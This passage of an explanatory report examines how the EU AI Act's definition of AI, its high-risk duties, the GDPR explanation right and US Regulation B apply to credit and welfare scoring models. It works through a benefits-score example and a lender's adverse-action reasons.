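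The finance industry interprets the same text the opposite way. The German insurance and banking industries welcomed it as an explicit exclusion of linear and logistic regression. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, argues that such models are deterministic and interpretable and do not change after deployment. However, the definition does not exempt models for being interpretable, and the Commission states that a system can meet the definition without learning after deployment.

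Advisense's *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025) takes a middle position. The consultancy thinks a logistic regression probably falls outside the Act if people chose its variables and its coefficients are fixed, but that selecting the variables automatically could bring it in. This line would be awkward to draw, because a computer usually calculates the coefficients even when people choose the variables, and many credit scores also use partly automated procedures to sort inputs such as age into bands.

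ICCL's argument is stronger for models fitted to data, but an institution cannot be sure a regulator will agree. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU Court of Justice can settle the matter, and its first cases under the Act may not do so. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes one in which a Bulgarian phone customer claims that a company's automatic calculation of fees comes under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) argued in May that neither of the two pending cases could succeed under that article yet.

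### One benefits score built four ways

Suppose an agency plans a new score to choose which family benefit claims to investigate. It could build the score in any of these ways.

| How the agency builds it | AI system under the Act? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff choose the items and the points | Probably not | People alone defined the rules |
| A computer derives the points from past cases | Probably | It learned from labelled examples |
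| Logistic regression | Disputed, but probably | The same, though paragraph 42 names the method |
| Boosted ensemble | Yes | It learned from labelled examples, and no exclusion plausibly applies |

The first two scores could be identical when printed, so the Act's definition depends less on a model's functional form than on how someone produced it. The first score might still count as AI, because the Commission counts some expert systems as AI, and these also apply rules that people wrote. Lawyers at Data Protection Report think the recital contradicts itself on this point. They suggest that organisations first ask whether a use would be high-risk, and then whether the tool is an AI system.

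For this agency, the use would almost certainly be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a very similar example, a system that flags benefit applications with signs of fraud or error for a caseworker to examine. That system is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal, and adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. The Act also treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from that category. It has no such exemption for benefits. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

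High-risk status brings duties to manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. None of these requires an inherently interpretable model. The duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, partly because technical standards were lacking. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

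The duties apply to systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If CNAF's current score is an AI system and its design stays the same, CNAF would have until then to comply. A private lender could keep using an unchanged model indefinitely without meeting the duties.

The 2026 regulation lets providers and deployers of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Confirming the disparities in the welfare cases required data on group membership. An agency whose score is not an AI system, such as a hand-made points list, could not rely on this permission and would need another legal basis to look for such disparities.

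### Explanations under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, whether or not the model used is artificial intelligence. The Court of Justice interpreted that right on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer had failed an automated credit check.

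The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard.

Publishing a readable model may therefore be enough in some cases but not others. In the loan example, the lender could probably satisfy the court by sending the applicant the points table with their own figures filled in (2 + 2 + 1 = 5). A linear formula with 300 weights probably would not be enough, even though every weight is visible. CNAF's odds ratios are harder to judge because the list is short enough to read but easy to misread.

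A black box can also meet the standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which a lender can do by rerunning a boosted ensemble with one entry altered. If the altered entry is a missed payment the bank recorded by mistake, the applicant learns which record to dispute. If it is a debt the applicant really has, the explanation shows how to qualify next time, but Freiesleben and colleagues' proofs imply that it cannot show that this refusal was wrong. This is a drawback because the court connected the right to an explanation with the right to contest the decision.

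The judgment has more effect on secrecy. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's.

This right also has a gap, because it mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A welfare agency could still argue that its inspectors choose whom to visit and that the score only ranks the files. That argument would be weak where inspectors check nearly everyone at the top of the list, as CNAF's reportedly do.

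### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, whether it used a points score or a neural network. Under Regulation B, which implements the statute, the reasons given must be the principal ones, and the lender may not say merely that the applicant's score was too low.

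According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the stated reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. The lender in the earlier example, which penalises people for completing its form in under four minutes, could give the time taken as a reason without explaining further.

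Even with a readable model, a lender has to decide which reasons are the principal ones. The commentary accepts more than one method. A lender may compare the applicant on each factor with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants. The table shows this comparison for the additive model in the loan example, using invented averages. Higher numbers mean more risk.

| Input | This applicant | Average among people who just qualified | Average among all applicants |
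|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Missed payments | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Time in the job | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Savings | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Compared with people who just qualified, the applicant does worst on debt payments (0.4 higher) and savings (0.2 higher). Compared with all applicants, the largest differences are in missed payments (0.7) and debt payments (0.6). If the lender gives two reasons, it will mention the missed payment only if it uses the second comparison. That entry was a mistake, and correcting it would have got the applicant the loan. An applicant who could see the whole model would not depend on which comparison the lender chose.

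In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. It also warned that post hoc methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. The Bureau can withdraw the circular, which is guidance, but the duty to give reasons is in the statute, which only Congress can change. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to remove claims based on unequal results from Regulation B would not change that duty.

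### What each kind of rule can miss

DUO's score for student grants shows the danger of rules that depend on how a model works. The AI Act probably would not cover the score, because its developers relied on their own experience instead of fitting it to data. Discrimination law did apply, but students got a remedy only after many years of checks. The Act's duties are meant to make institutions look for such problems before launch.

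The definition may also discourage agencies from basing their scores on data. An agency that fits a points score to a random sample of files, as Rudin would recommend, probably has to meet the high-risk duties, while one that chooses the points in a meeting probably doesn't, even though nobody knows whether its score predicts anything. A rule that covered every automated score used to select people for investigation would remove this incentive.

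Rules that require only an explanation can also fail because the explanation may be false. Suppose a lender takes the reasons in its refusal letters from a simple model that imitates its black box. Some of those reasons will be untrue, as Rudin warned, but every letter may still look specific, and a regulator who read only the letters would find nothing wrong.

Both EU data protection law and Regulation B forbid this on paper, since each requires an account of what the lender actually did. Enforcing the rule requires access to the model. A regulator could sample refusal letters, improve the factor given in each letter and rerun the model to see whether the predicted risk falls. A factor may matter only in combination with another, so the regulator would sometimes have to change two or three together. With a points score, the regulator could check the same letters by adding up the points again.
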